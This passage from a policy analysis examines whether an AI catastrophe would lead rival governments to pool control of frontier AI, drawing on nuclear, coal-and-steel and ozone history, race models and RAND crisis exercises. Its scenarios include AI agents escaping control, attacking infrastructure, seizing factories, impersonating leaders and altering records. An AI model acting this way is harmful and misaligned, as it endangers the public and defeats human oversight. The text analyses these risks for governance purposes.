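Each government asked the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to give up both at once. If the deal then collapsed, the Americans would keep both the information and the bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by Oppenheimer's consultants, had presented a similar feature as an advantage. The existing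 plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

Soviet officials had other reasons for suspicion. Inspectors could identify targets for an attack, and their presence might weaken a government that depended on secrecy. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, and a Soviet scientific adviser predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice.

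The public argument was mostly about the veto, which mattered less because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had made so much of the veto that he could hardly compromise on it. Time's *Atomic Age*, written during the talks, says he seemed to treat any suggested change to his plan as an outrage.

Soviet archives show that Moscow's position shifted slightly, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says neither side "budged an inch" in six months. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested in November that Moscow accept permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. These bodies would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

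On 30 December the commission approved its report, including Baruch's main demands, by ten votes to none, as reported in a New York Herald Tribune article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947, within a year and a half of Hiroshima.

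### Why fear of the bomb was not enough

Zaidi and Dafoe say that any one of several causes could have produced the failure. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians doubt he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

Many American officials did not want to give up their atomic bombs either. The US army was shrinking, and the bombs seemed the cheapest way to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Officials also expected their monopoly to last for many years. In 1944, two senior science advisers had warned that other countries could catch up within about four years, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to do so. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

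Better diplomacy would probably not have solved the underlying problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets to a country that already had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with junior status or two rivals of roughly equal strength.

The negotiations failed because the two governments lacked a sequence of steps that each considered safe. The severity dilemma does not explain the failure, since the disaster was enormous, it came while the arms race could still have been prevented, and both governments were able to negotiate. If the lack of such a sequence is also the main obstacle to pooling frontier AI, a disaster of exactly the right severity could still fail to produce an agreement.

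However, neither government had suffered an atomic attack. Japan had, and it took no part in the talks. Many Americans saw the bomb as a weapon that had won a war, whereas an AI disaster that killed people in both the United States and China would be a failure for both.

The United States and China are also closer to parity in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate the gap at about six months. A smaller gap could make it easier to agree on terms under which both sides give up similar things at the same time. But Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, and there is no obvious point at which a further lead stops being useful, whereas extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can always retaliate.

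One blog post on the episode, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later history gives this some support. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors now check nuclear material in most countries, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But partial measures did not stop the main rivals from building more bombs. The number in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

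### Coal and steel

On 9 May 1950, five years after the war in Europe ended, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority. Armies needed both materials, so shared control would make it hard for either country to prepare for war in secret. Schuman wanted to make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". According to the European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950*, he said Europe would not be made all at once, and that concrete achievements would first have to create solidarity.

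France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951, 11 months after Schuman's speech. It took effect in July 1952, and a common market in coal opened in February 1953, almost eight years after the end of the war.

The High Authority had nine members, who decided by majority vote and could not take instructions from their governments. It could tax coal and steel companies, fine them for breaking its rules, and ban cartels and mergers. It could also stop a company from borrowing for an investment that would depend on forbidden subsidies. A court settled disputes with binding rulings.

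The companies still owned their mines and mills, so this was less than Oppenheimer's consultants had wanted for uranium. The High Authority also needed the support of national ministers before it could impose production quotas in a glut. When coal piled up in 1959, it asked for their support and they refused. The Community was therefore a limited form of pooling that covered two industries and left governments some control over the most painful decisions.

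### Why France and West Germany could agree

The Allies had defeated Germany completely, and in 1950 they still limited how much steel West Germany could make. An international authority allocated coal and steel from the Ruhr, its industrial heartland. Two weeks after Schuman's speech, his adviser Jean Monnet, who had devised the plan, had to explain it to the Allied High Commission, the American, British and French body that supervised West Germany (the statement is listed in CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration*). For Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, pooling meant replacing controls imposed by foreigners with controls his country would share as an equal.

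France also gained. It could not expect the Allied limits to last, because the United States wanted West German industry to help rebuild and defend Western Europe. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that the French plan was largely a way to protect France's industrial programme, which needed German coal. On this view, the French government proposed pooling because it was losing its separate control over Germany.

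The United States supported the plan from the start. It was already paying for much of Western Europe's recovery and had promised in 1949, through NATO, to defend the region. American officials in Germany pressed reluctant steelmakers to accept the treaty's terms, and in 1954 the US government lent the High Authority $100 million. With American troops nearby, France had less to fear from a German recovery.

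A common enemy also helped. The Soviet Union had blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949, and North Korea invaded South Korea five days after talks on the treaty began. All six members were on the American side of the Cold War, so they were no longer rivals in the sense that matters for frontier AI. The United States and the Soviet Union, the most dangerous rivals of the period, pooled nothing with each other.

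The six governments that had pooled coal and steel also signed a treaty in May 1952 to create a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. By then Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the Soviet threat seemed less urgent. Many French politicians also objected to giving up control of their army or to rearming Germany. Frontier AI is a commercial technology like steel, but governments increasingly value it for protection, as they do armies.

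### What the winners of great wars can do

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compared the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945 and after the end of the Cold War. He argued that a great war can destroy the old international order and leave one state much stronger than the rest. Because dominating the others would take a lot of resources and its lead will shrink, the winner may offer them a bargain instead. It accepts limits on how it uses its power and gives weaker states some protection against being dominated or abandoned. In return, they accept rules that will continue to favour it after its lead has gone.

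Ikenberry thought this bargain works best when the winner is very strong and democratic. Other governments can watch a democracy argue over its policies and can lobby it, so they have more reason to trust its promises. This helps explain why the settlement of 1945 produced stronger institutions than the settlements of 1815 and 1919 did.

The Coal and Steel Community fits this account well, since it developed within an American-led order. The Baruch Plan began similarly, with a leading state trying to turn a temporary monopoly into lasting rules. But the Soviet Union had also won the war and was strong enough to refuse.

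If Ikenberry is right, deaths matter mainly because they change the balance of power. The end of the Cold War is useful evidence because power shifted greatly without a war between the superpowers. In the following decade, governments created the World Trade Organization, which could issue binding rulings on trade disputes, and 11 European countries handed control of their money to a common central bank. The central bank pooled more control than the Coal and Steel Community had, and no new catastrophe preceded it, although its members, like the Community's, were allies.

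An AI-made pandemic or a week of power cuts might hurt the leading states about equally and leave each still able to reject the other's terms. If it hurt one far more, the other could shape any new authority to suit itself, and the weaker state might see the result as a surrender.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how far governments can go toward shared control without mass death. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies resisted regulation for a decade. Then British scientists reported in 1985 that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring.

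Much of the necessary work was already under way when the scientists published their finding. The UN Environment Programme had been running negotiations, and governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months earlier. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, said in 1986 that it could offer substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. With a profitable alternative in sight, it dropped its opposition to international limits. The Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, then pushed for a strong treaty.

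The first version of the treaty required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. Poorer countries got extra time and, later, funding, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The Soviet Union joined after winning permission to count factories it was already building toward its baseline. Governments later tightened the treaty until it covered nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals, and countries have phased out about 98% of them compared with 1990.

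This reached the "agreed limits" rung of the ladder, with one element of pooled control. A two-thirds majority of members can speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds even members who voted against it. In practice, members have almost always decided by consensus.

The Montreal Protocol is evidence that Cold War rivals can accept binding limits without a large death toll, but it is weaker evidence that they would pool control of frontier AI without a disaster. A country that gave up CFCs could buy another refrigerant, and its army was no weaker. Scientists can also detect illegal CFC production by measuring the air. In 2018 they found unexpected emissions this way, which they later traced largely to eastern China. A lead in AI has no comparable substitute, and air measurements can't reveal a secret training run.

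### Did catastrophe cause pooling or only allow it?

The table includes the settlement after the First World War, which is the best comparison for the Coal and Steel Community because it involved many of the same countries.

| Case | Harm beforehand | Capacity left | Relation between the main parties | Result on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement of 1919 | Perhaps 20 million dead | Strained but working in France and Germany | Winners facing a defeated but mostly unoccupied Germany | No pooling, and arms limits only for the losers |
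| Baruch Plan, 1946 | More than 60 million dead | High enough to negotiate | Two strong rivals, one with the bomb | None |
| Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | The same war | Largely restored, with American help | An occupied former enemy and its neighbours, with a common threat | Pooling in two industries |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No mass death | Intact | Cold War rivals with compatible interests | Agreed limits |

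France lost about 1.4 million soldiers in the First World War, more than twice its total deaths in the Second, but it did not then pool its coal with Germany. In 1923, after Germany fell behind on its reparations, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr to take the coal. The United States had rejected the peace treaty and promised France no protection, and France and Germany had no common enemy they feared more than each other.

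Severity therefore cannot explain why France chose pooling after the second war and not the first. The Second World War made pooling possible by leaving Germany occupied and establishing lasting American power in Europe. The decision came five years later, when France needed a new way to limit German industry and West Germany wanted to escape Allied controls. The two countries would almost certainly not have agreed in 1951 without the war, but the war alone did not cause the agreement.

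There are very few cases to learn from. The First World War, the Second World War and COVID-19 each killed more than ten million people, and none led rival great powers to pool control of a dangerous technology. That is compatible with the original values in this reference's worked example, which imply roughly a 15% to 23% chance that governments would want a joint authority and be able to create one after disasters of those sizes. If those values were correct, there would still be about a 50% chance that none of the three disasters produced one.

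The Coal and Steel Community does not change that count, because its members had stopped being rivals before they pooled anything. If an AI catastrophe left both the United States and China standing, neither would be in West Germany's position, and no stronger ally could guarantee the bargain.

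## Would an AI catastrophe unite rivals or speed up their race?

If an AI disaster left both the United States and China standing, the two governments could slow down together, or each could speed up to stay ahead. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, gives a reason to expect them to speed up. In Tan's model, discussed earlier, fear of a shared disaster does not slow a race and can make it faster.

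### How the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan considers two countries racing to deploy AGI. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. What each can expect depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of AGI that works safely
- π, the chance that it is safe
- D, the harm each country suffers if it is not
- I, what the leader spends to deploy it
- S, the follower's share of the value

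The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country gains by going first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

D cancels because the same expected loss appears in both payoffs. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and the advantage of going first is πV − I.

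Suppose safe AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, it is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would do 200 in damage to each country. The country that deploys first expects 80 − 40 − 10 = 30 and its rival expects −40, so the advantage of going first is 70. If a warning shot then convinces both governments that a disaster would do 600 in damage to each country, the first to deploy expects −50 and its rival −120, but the advantage is still 70. Each government expects to lose by deploying AGI but to lose more if its rival deploys first, so both still race.

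Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values in which governments race against their own interests. In the example, a country will race if AGI is worth more than 12.5. But a leader breaks even only if AGI is worth at least 62.5 when a disaster would cause a loss of 200, and at least 162.5 when the loss would be 600. The region therefore widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

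### When a warning makes the race faster

The two governments may also disagree about whose AGI is safer. Suppose each thinks its own is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. The advantage of going first is then 70 + 0.2D, where D is the harm from a disaster, so it is 110 if D is 200 and 190 if D is 600. Tan calls the extra amount the "saviour premium", because each country wants to win partly to save everyone from its rival's carelessness. Both governments can reason this way, although at most one can be right. The government that fears disaster more has the stronger reason to hurry.

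Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have each already justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead that way.

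### What would reverse the result?

The table shows how changing one part of the example at a time affects the advantage of going first. A negative number means a country does better by waiting.

| Change to the example | Advantage if a disaster costs 200 | Advantage if it costs 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| A country thinks its rival's AGI is only 60% likely to be safe | 110 | 190 |
| A country thinks its own AGI is only 60% likely to be safe | 10 | −70 |
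| Both AGIs are only 40% likely to be safe | 30 | 30 |
| The follower gets 45% of the value | −2 | −2 |
| The follower suffers only 40% of the harm | 46 | −2 |
| If one country waits, the other is 75% likely to wait too | 40 | −20 |

A real warning shot would probably make people think AGI was less likely to be safe and more harmful if unsafe, which would reduce the value of winning the race. But in the example, at least one country would still gain by going first unless the chance that AGI is safe fell below 10%.

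The assumption that both countries suffer equally is reasonable for human extinction but less so for a disaster that people survive, since a failed system might do most of its damage in the country that built it. The cancellation is therefore weakest for disasters that could serve as a warning.

Tan suggests deliberately making the costs unequal. A country would have to deposit money before deploying AGI and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make a country act in both countries' interests, the penalty would have to be twice the harm that a disaster would do to each. Tan admits that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, and that a government might decide that dominance was worth a smaller penalty. No existing authority could collect the money from Washington or Beijing, either.

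Guaranteeing the side that is behind a share of the value would work better because it would reduce the fear of coming second. Governments could promise to share profits, but military superiority is harder to divide. A joint authority would avoid this problem if its members jointly owned everything it built.

### Could each side trust the other to wait?

The most questionable assumption is that if one country waits, its rival will deploy AGI. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If both countries could hold back, greater danger from AGI would likewise make deploying it first less attractive.

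In the example, if the loss from a disaster would be 200, a country should go first even if it is certain its rival would wait. If the loss would be 600, it should wait as long as it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to wait too. At a loss of 2,000, that threshold drops to about 18%. A warning shot can therefore reduce how much trust an agreement needs, though it doesn't change the incentive to beat a determined rival.

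Restraint is possible in several other models because both sides can choose it. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that cooperation can be stable if the cost of unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while the countries in his model are already racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the problem as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if its rival did, but not if its rival raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains a similar situation using the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag is better for both, but each will settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to.

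The country that is behind may be harder to persuade to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a possible outcome in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while its rival keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A disaster that frightened only the leader could therefore change who was ahead without ending the race.

Trust also depends on how quickly each side could catch the other cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an AI agreement at 1 and of a race that ends in catastrophe at 0. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the first country to cheat would win 90% of the races that avoid catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, so the agreement fails. If inspectors would detect cheating fast enough to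 cut that share to 50%, cheating is worth only 0.8 and the agreement holds. Even without better inspections, a warning shot that raised the estimated chance of catastrophe to 50% would reduce the value of cheating to 0.9, and the agreement would hold.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Tan adds that monitoring could backfire late in a race, because a country that learned its rival was about to deploy AGI might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

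### Are both countries racing?

Rendall and colleagues question a premise of Tan's model, arguing that China has not obviously been behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. In their view, American officials and companies have done most to promote the idea of a race, and could provoke China into joining one. They warn that the United States could then lose, the competition could start a war, or both countries could lose control of AI.

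If they are right, an American government that slowed down after a disaster might find that China had less reason to race than Washington had assumed, but announcing an emergency programme to win would give China a reason to race.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes them careless about losing control of AI, but also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A disaster that convinced them of the danger could make them more careful and readier to negotiate, but it could also lead them to consider sabotaging or bombing a rival's data centres. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be very risky, though governments have taken such risks before, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

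### A threat to rulers themselves

Rivals might unite partly because an AI beyond human control could kill or overthrow their leaders. Politicians usually survive the disasters they fail to prevent, such as oil spills and reactor fires, and sometimes act only because the public is angry. If leaders understood that they were in danger themselves, they might respond with the urgency and resources they would give to a threatened invasion.

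Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that rivals would also have little to gain by racing. In their example, each country gets 5 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. A government that accepted these values would have no reason to race against a rival that held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation is fairly realistic if the leading countries come to understand the risks.

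The United States and China have some shared understanding to build on. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements in which experts in both countries worried about AI escaping human control. Chinese security requirements also called for companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, or copy or modify themselves. But Wasil and Durgin deliberately looked for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection does not show how common these worries are among the people who would decide whether to cooperate.

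Even if leaders treated AI like a war, they might not pool control of it. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain and the Soviet Union became allies within three weeks, despite years of hostility. But the United States and Britain still kept the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviets. An AI that threatened everyone could bring rivals together to fight it while each kept its own frontier AI programme. They might even want those programmes more, as weapons against the threatening AI.

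### What disasters do to diplomacy

Ilan Kelman studies whether disasters help enemies make peace. He summarizes the case studies on the website Disaster Diplomacy as showing that disasters can speed up diplomacy for weeks or months if it already has some other basis, such as trade links or secret negotiations. They do not create new diplomatic opportunities, and some make conflicts worse. Over several years, changes of leadership, distrust and old grievances matter more than the disaster.

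The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 had opposite effects in two civil wars. In Aceh, Indonesia, the government and separatist rebels had already been exploring new talks, and they signed a peace agreement less than eight months after the tsunami. In Sri Lanka, the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over how to share aid, and full-scale war resumed in 2006. The tsunami killed far more people in Aceh, but the Indonesian government and the rebels also had other reasons to settle, so the death toll alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

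E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* applies the same conclusion to preparations made before a disaster, such as shared flood warnings and vaccination campaigns. These preparations can support a peace process that has another basis, but they do not start one.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel, so a disaster could now speed up existing diplomacy. But the talks are about sharing information and testing practices. Kelman's findings suggest that a disaster might quickly produce a better channel or a list of reportable incidents, while pooling would require a negotiation that nobody has started.

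AI could be an exception because the disaster would involve the technology under negotiation. Unlike an earthquake, which does not change what two countries are fighting over, an AI catastrophe could make each side value its own programme less. It could also give them something new to fight about. A country that stops training frontier AI also gives up a possible military advantage, which is a bigger sacrifice than sending rescuers after an earthquake.

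### Rallying behind the government

A catastrophe also changes politics at home. In 1970, the political scientist John Mueller described how Americans tend to rally behind their president during a sudden international crisis. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51% to 90% in about two weeks.

That kind of popularity can help a leader make an unpopular deal with a rival, since opponents are less willing to attack concessions during an emergency. It can also help a leader reject a deal. Russia cooperated with the United States after September 11, accepting American military bases in Central Asia for the war in Afghanistan. But that December, Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences since 1972.

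Rallies around a leader are strongest when there is an outside enemy to blame. If an American company's AI caused a disaster in the United States, voters might blame the company or the government that had failed to regulate it. The president would then have a reason to stress any sign of Chinese involvement. After an accident in a Chinese laboratory, China's leaders would have a similar reason to stress any sign of American involvement, even though they do not face competitive national elections.

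### What officials chose in crisis exercises

The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which officials and experts respond to an imaginary AI crisis. The research organisation RAND has run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In total, 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

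In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are still spreading and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

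The participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected source | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

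Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help against a rogue AI. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action. But they found some measures that made sense in every case, such as protecting vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

In all four runs, participants said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that a private channel set up beforehand would help. This supports the view that a common threat can unite rivals. But participants also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Smith and colleagues record proposals for emergency cooperation but none for joint control of AI development.

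The exercises had no Chinese team to accept or refuse an American request for help. After a week, the organisers also told participants who was responsible, which made cooperation much easier to recommend. A real government might have to act on conflicting evidence. The scenario in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* is closer to that. It starts with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then adds signs of foreign interference.

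*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced different problems from their US counterparts. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Participants spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. Acting against the developer meant admitting the government's failure and damaging a strategic company. Then an equally capable rival model appeared that was free to download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solved the problem. Participants wanted international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

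### Whose AI was it?

When one country's laboratory has an accident, the other country sees it as a rival's accident. Suppose an American system causes a disaster and everyone lowers their estimate of the chance that American AGI would be safe from 80% to 60%. In Tan's model, with the loss from a disaster set at 600, China's advantage from going first rises from 70 to 190, while the United States would now do better to let China lead.

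No American government is likely to accept that. Washington might instead decide that both countries' systems are only 60% likely to be safe, which would leave it with an advantage of 50 from going first. It would keep racing, and so would China. An accident would slow both countries only if each saw it as evidence about its own systems. That is more likely if their companies use similar methods and investigators can show that those methods caused the failure.

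An accident at home gives a government the best chance to learn what went wrong, but also the strongest reason to hide it. The European exercises suggest that a government may hesitate even when the facts are fairly clear if the company responsible is a national champion. A rival country would then see an unexplained disaster and an apparent cover-up.

A deliberate attack by a rival is the worst case for cooperation, because the victim has an enemy to punish and a reason to build better weapons. Cooperation is more likely after an attack by terrorists, because both governments would want to keep powerful systems away from such groups and could agree on limits for outsiders without limiting themselves.

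If nobody can identify the source of a catastrophe, each government may choose the explanation that suits it, as in the dispute over COVID-19's origin. Even with proof that AI agents had acted on their own, a victim could still suspect that someone had released them on purpose.

Disagreement about the source of an attack can make governments much less willing to pool. In this reference's earlier example, their willingness was 0.6 after a loss of control that killed a million people. Suppose that figure applies only if both governments agree that nobody ordered the attack, and that willingness is 0.05 if they don't. If they agree 40% of the time, average willingness is 0.27, less than half the original figure.

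Quickly tracing an attack is therefore more valuable than it would be for police work alone. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems rapidly, and many noted that AI talent was concentrated in private companies. But an American finding would not necessarily convince Beijing, so investigators would need evidence that both governments could check.

### Answering dangerous AI with more AI

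Governments may also respond to harmful AI by building more AI to defend against it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised the term "defensive acceleration" in 2023 to describe speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In all four RAND runs, at least some participants argued that defending against AI cyberattacks would probably require AI. They wanted plans for developing and deploying these defences quickly during an attack.

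This is a sensible reaction to an attack already under way. A hospital whose computers are being attacked by AI agents needs software that can respond as quickly. But a model that finds flaws for defenders to repair can usually also find flaws for attackers to exploit, so a programme meant to improve defence can make attacks more effective too.

A country's efforts to protect itself after an AI disaster can make a rival feel less safe, a problem international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. If the United States doubled its spending on AI after a disaster and called the programme defensive, China would have trouble telling whether that was true.

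Some defences create less suspicion because they do not depend on more capable AI. RAND's participants wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, secure communications, and shutdown switches that no AI could override. A country could install all of these during a pause in frontier training. Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals to develop kinds of AI that favour defenders, but say more research is needed on whether and how governments could shift the balance this way.

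They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. No country benefits if its rival loses control of AI, so governments have a similar reason to share methods for controlling it.

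In Tan's model, sharing safety research could also reduce the incentive to race. If each country thinks its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 60%, and a disaster would mean a loss of 600, the advantage of going first is 190. If shared research convinces both that the rival's AGI is as safe as their own, the advantage drops to 70. They would still race, but a more frightening disaster would no longer make them race harder. A government could start sharing without waiting for a treaty, although some safety methods also make AI more useful and could help a rival catch up.

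## What could governments still do after a severe catastrophe?

Rival governments that wanted to stop racing would still have to reach an agreement and carry it out. In this reference's worked example, their capacity to do so (C) is 0.7 after a million deaths and 0.15 after a hundred million. But that capacity has several parts, and the number of deaths is a poor predictor of which parts would still work.

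### What a joint authority would need

To set up a joint authority after a catastrophe, governments would need:

- leaders whom other states recognise and their own officials obey
- communications that both sides trust
- inspectors, and records of where the advanced chips are
- the legal and physical power to shut down data centres
- a public that mostly follows instructions
- money and attention left over from relief work

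Losing any one of these six could stop them. If each independently had a 90% chance of surviving, one government would have a 53% chance of keeping all six, and two governments would have a 28% chance of both doing so. In practice, the parts would often survive or fail together, so the odds would be somewhat better.

| Part | Severe pandemic | Long power and network failure | Uncontained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
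| Leaders | Some ill or dead, with deputies in charge | Alive but out of touch with officials | Alive but easy to impersonate |
| Communications | Working, with fewer staff | Mostly down within hours | Working but unreliable |
| Inspectors and chip records | Travel is difficult | Digital records are out of reach | An AI may have altered the records |
| Power over data centres | Intact, if officials are free to use it | Hardly needed while the sites are dark | Copies may be running elsewhere |
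| Public obedience | High at first, then falling | Depends on food and water | Weakened by false messages |
| Money and attention | Spent on hospitals | Spent on repairs and supplies | Focused on AI, but on containing it |

### Governments in the 1918 pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of humanity. The same share today would be about 230 million. Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, was seriously ill for more than a week in September 1918, and President Woodrow Wilson fell ill during the Paris peace talks the following April, but both governments kept working. The United States cancelled a draft call for 142,000 men in October 1918 but held its congressional elections in November, and the warring powers signed an armistice during the pandemic's deadliest wave.

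A hundred million deaths today would be only about 1.2% of humanity, so a C of 0.15 looks too low for a pandemic of that size. Raising C to 0.7 increases the chance of timely pooling in that row of the example from 2.4% to 11%. This assumes governments would be as willing to pool as the example supposes, and the response to COVID-19 makes that doubtful.

Government did fail in some places. In Western Samoa, then under New Zealand's military administration, influenza killed about a fifth of the population within weeks. The administrator did not accept American Samoa's offer of medical help.

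Modern states also depend more on specialists than they did in 1918. American pandemic plans from 2006 assumed that up to 40% of workers might miss work during the worst weeks. A foreign ministry could probably still negotiate with 40% of its staff missing, but a power station might not have enough trained operators to run safely. A pandemic much deadlier than influenza could therefore cause infrastructure to fail.

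Public obedience may not last either. Most people in San Francisco wore masks when the city ordered them to in autumn 1918, but when it brought the order back in January 1919, some residents formed an Anti-Mask League. A halt to frontier AI training, however, would require much less of ordinary people, since it would mainly bind a few companies and their suppliers.

### When the power and the networks fail

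A state can survive one day without electricity. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. Internet traffic fell by about 80% in Spain and 90% in Portugal over the next five hours, according to the network company Cloudflare. Both governments still held emergency meetings that day, and engineers had restored nearly all the power by the next morning.

Even a short network failure can make it hard for the people repairing it to communicate. In July 2022, a faulty update cut off more than 12 million customers of the Canadian telecoms company Rogers for about a day. At first, many of its engineers had trouble reaching one another because their phones used the Rogers network. Officials trying to negotiate a halt to AI development would have the same problem if they relied on the networks that had failed.

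A government can survive a long outage but lack basic information, as happened in Puerto Rico. Hurricane Maria knocked out the island's whole power grid and about 95% of its mobile phone sites in September 2017, and the last customers waited 11 months for electricity. The local government did not know how many people had died. Its official count was still 64 in August 2018, when it accepted an estimate of 2,975. A government in that position would also struggle to account for its country's AI chips.

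The rest of the United States could also send Puerto Rico crews, fuel and money. If the same disaster hit the United States and China together, neither would have a helper of that size.

Slow communications do not rule out a deal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach John F. Kennedy in readable form, and the two governments still reached a settlement within days. But they had working embassies, and each could tell whether the other was keeping its promises, because American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba. Aerial photographs would not show whether a government had stopped training an AI model.

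### Fighting an uncontained AI

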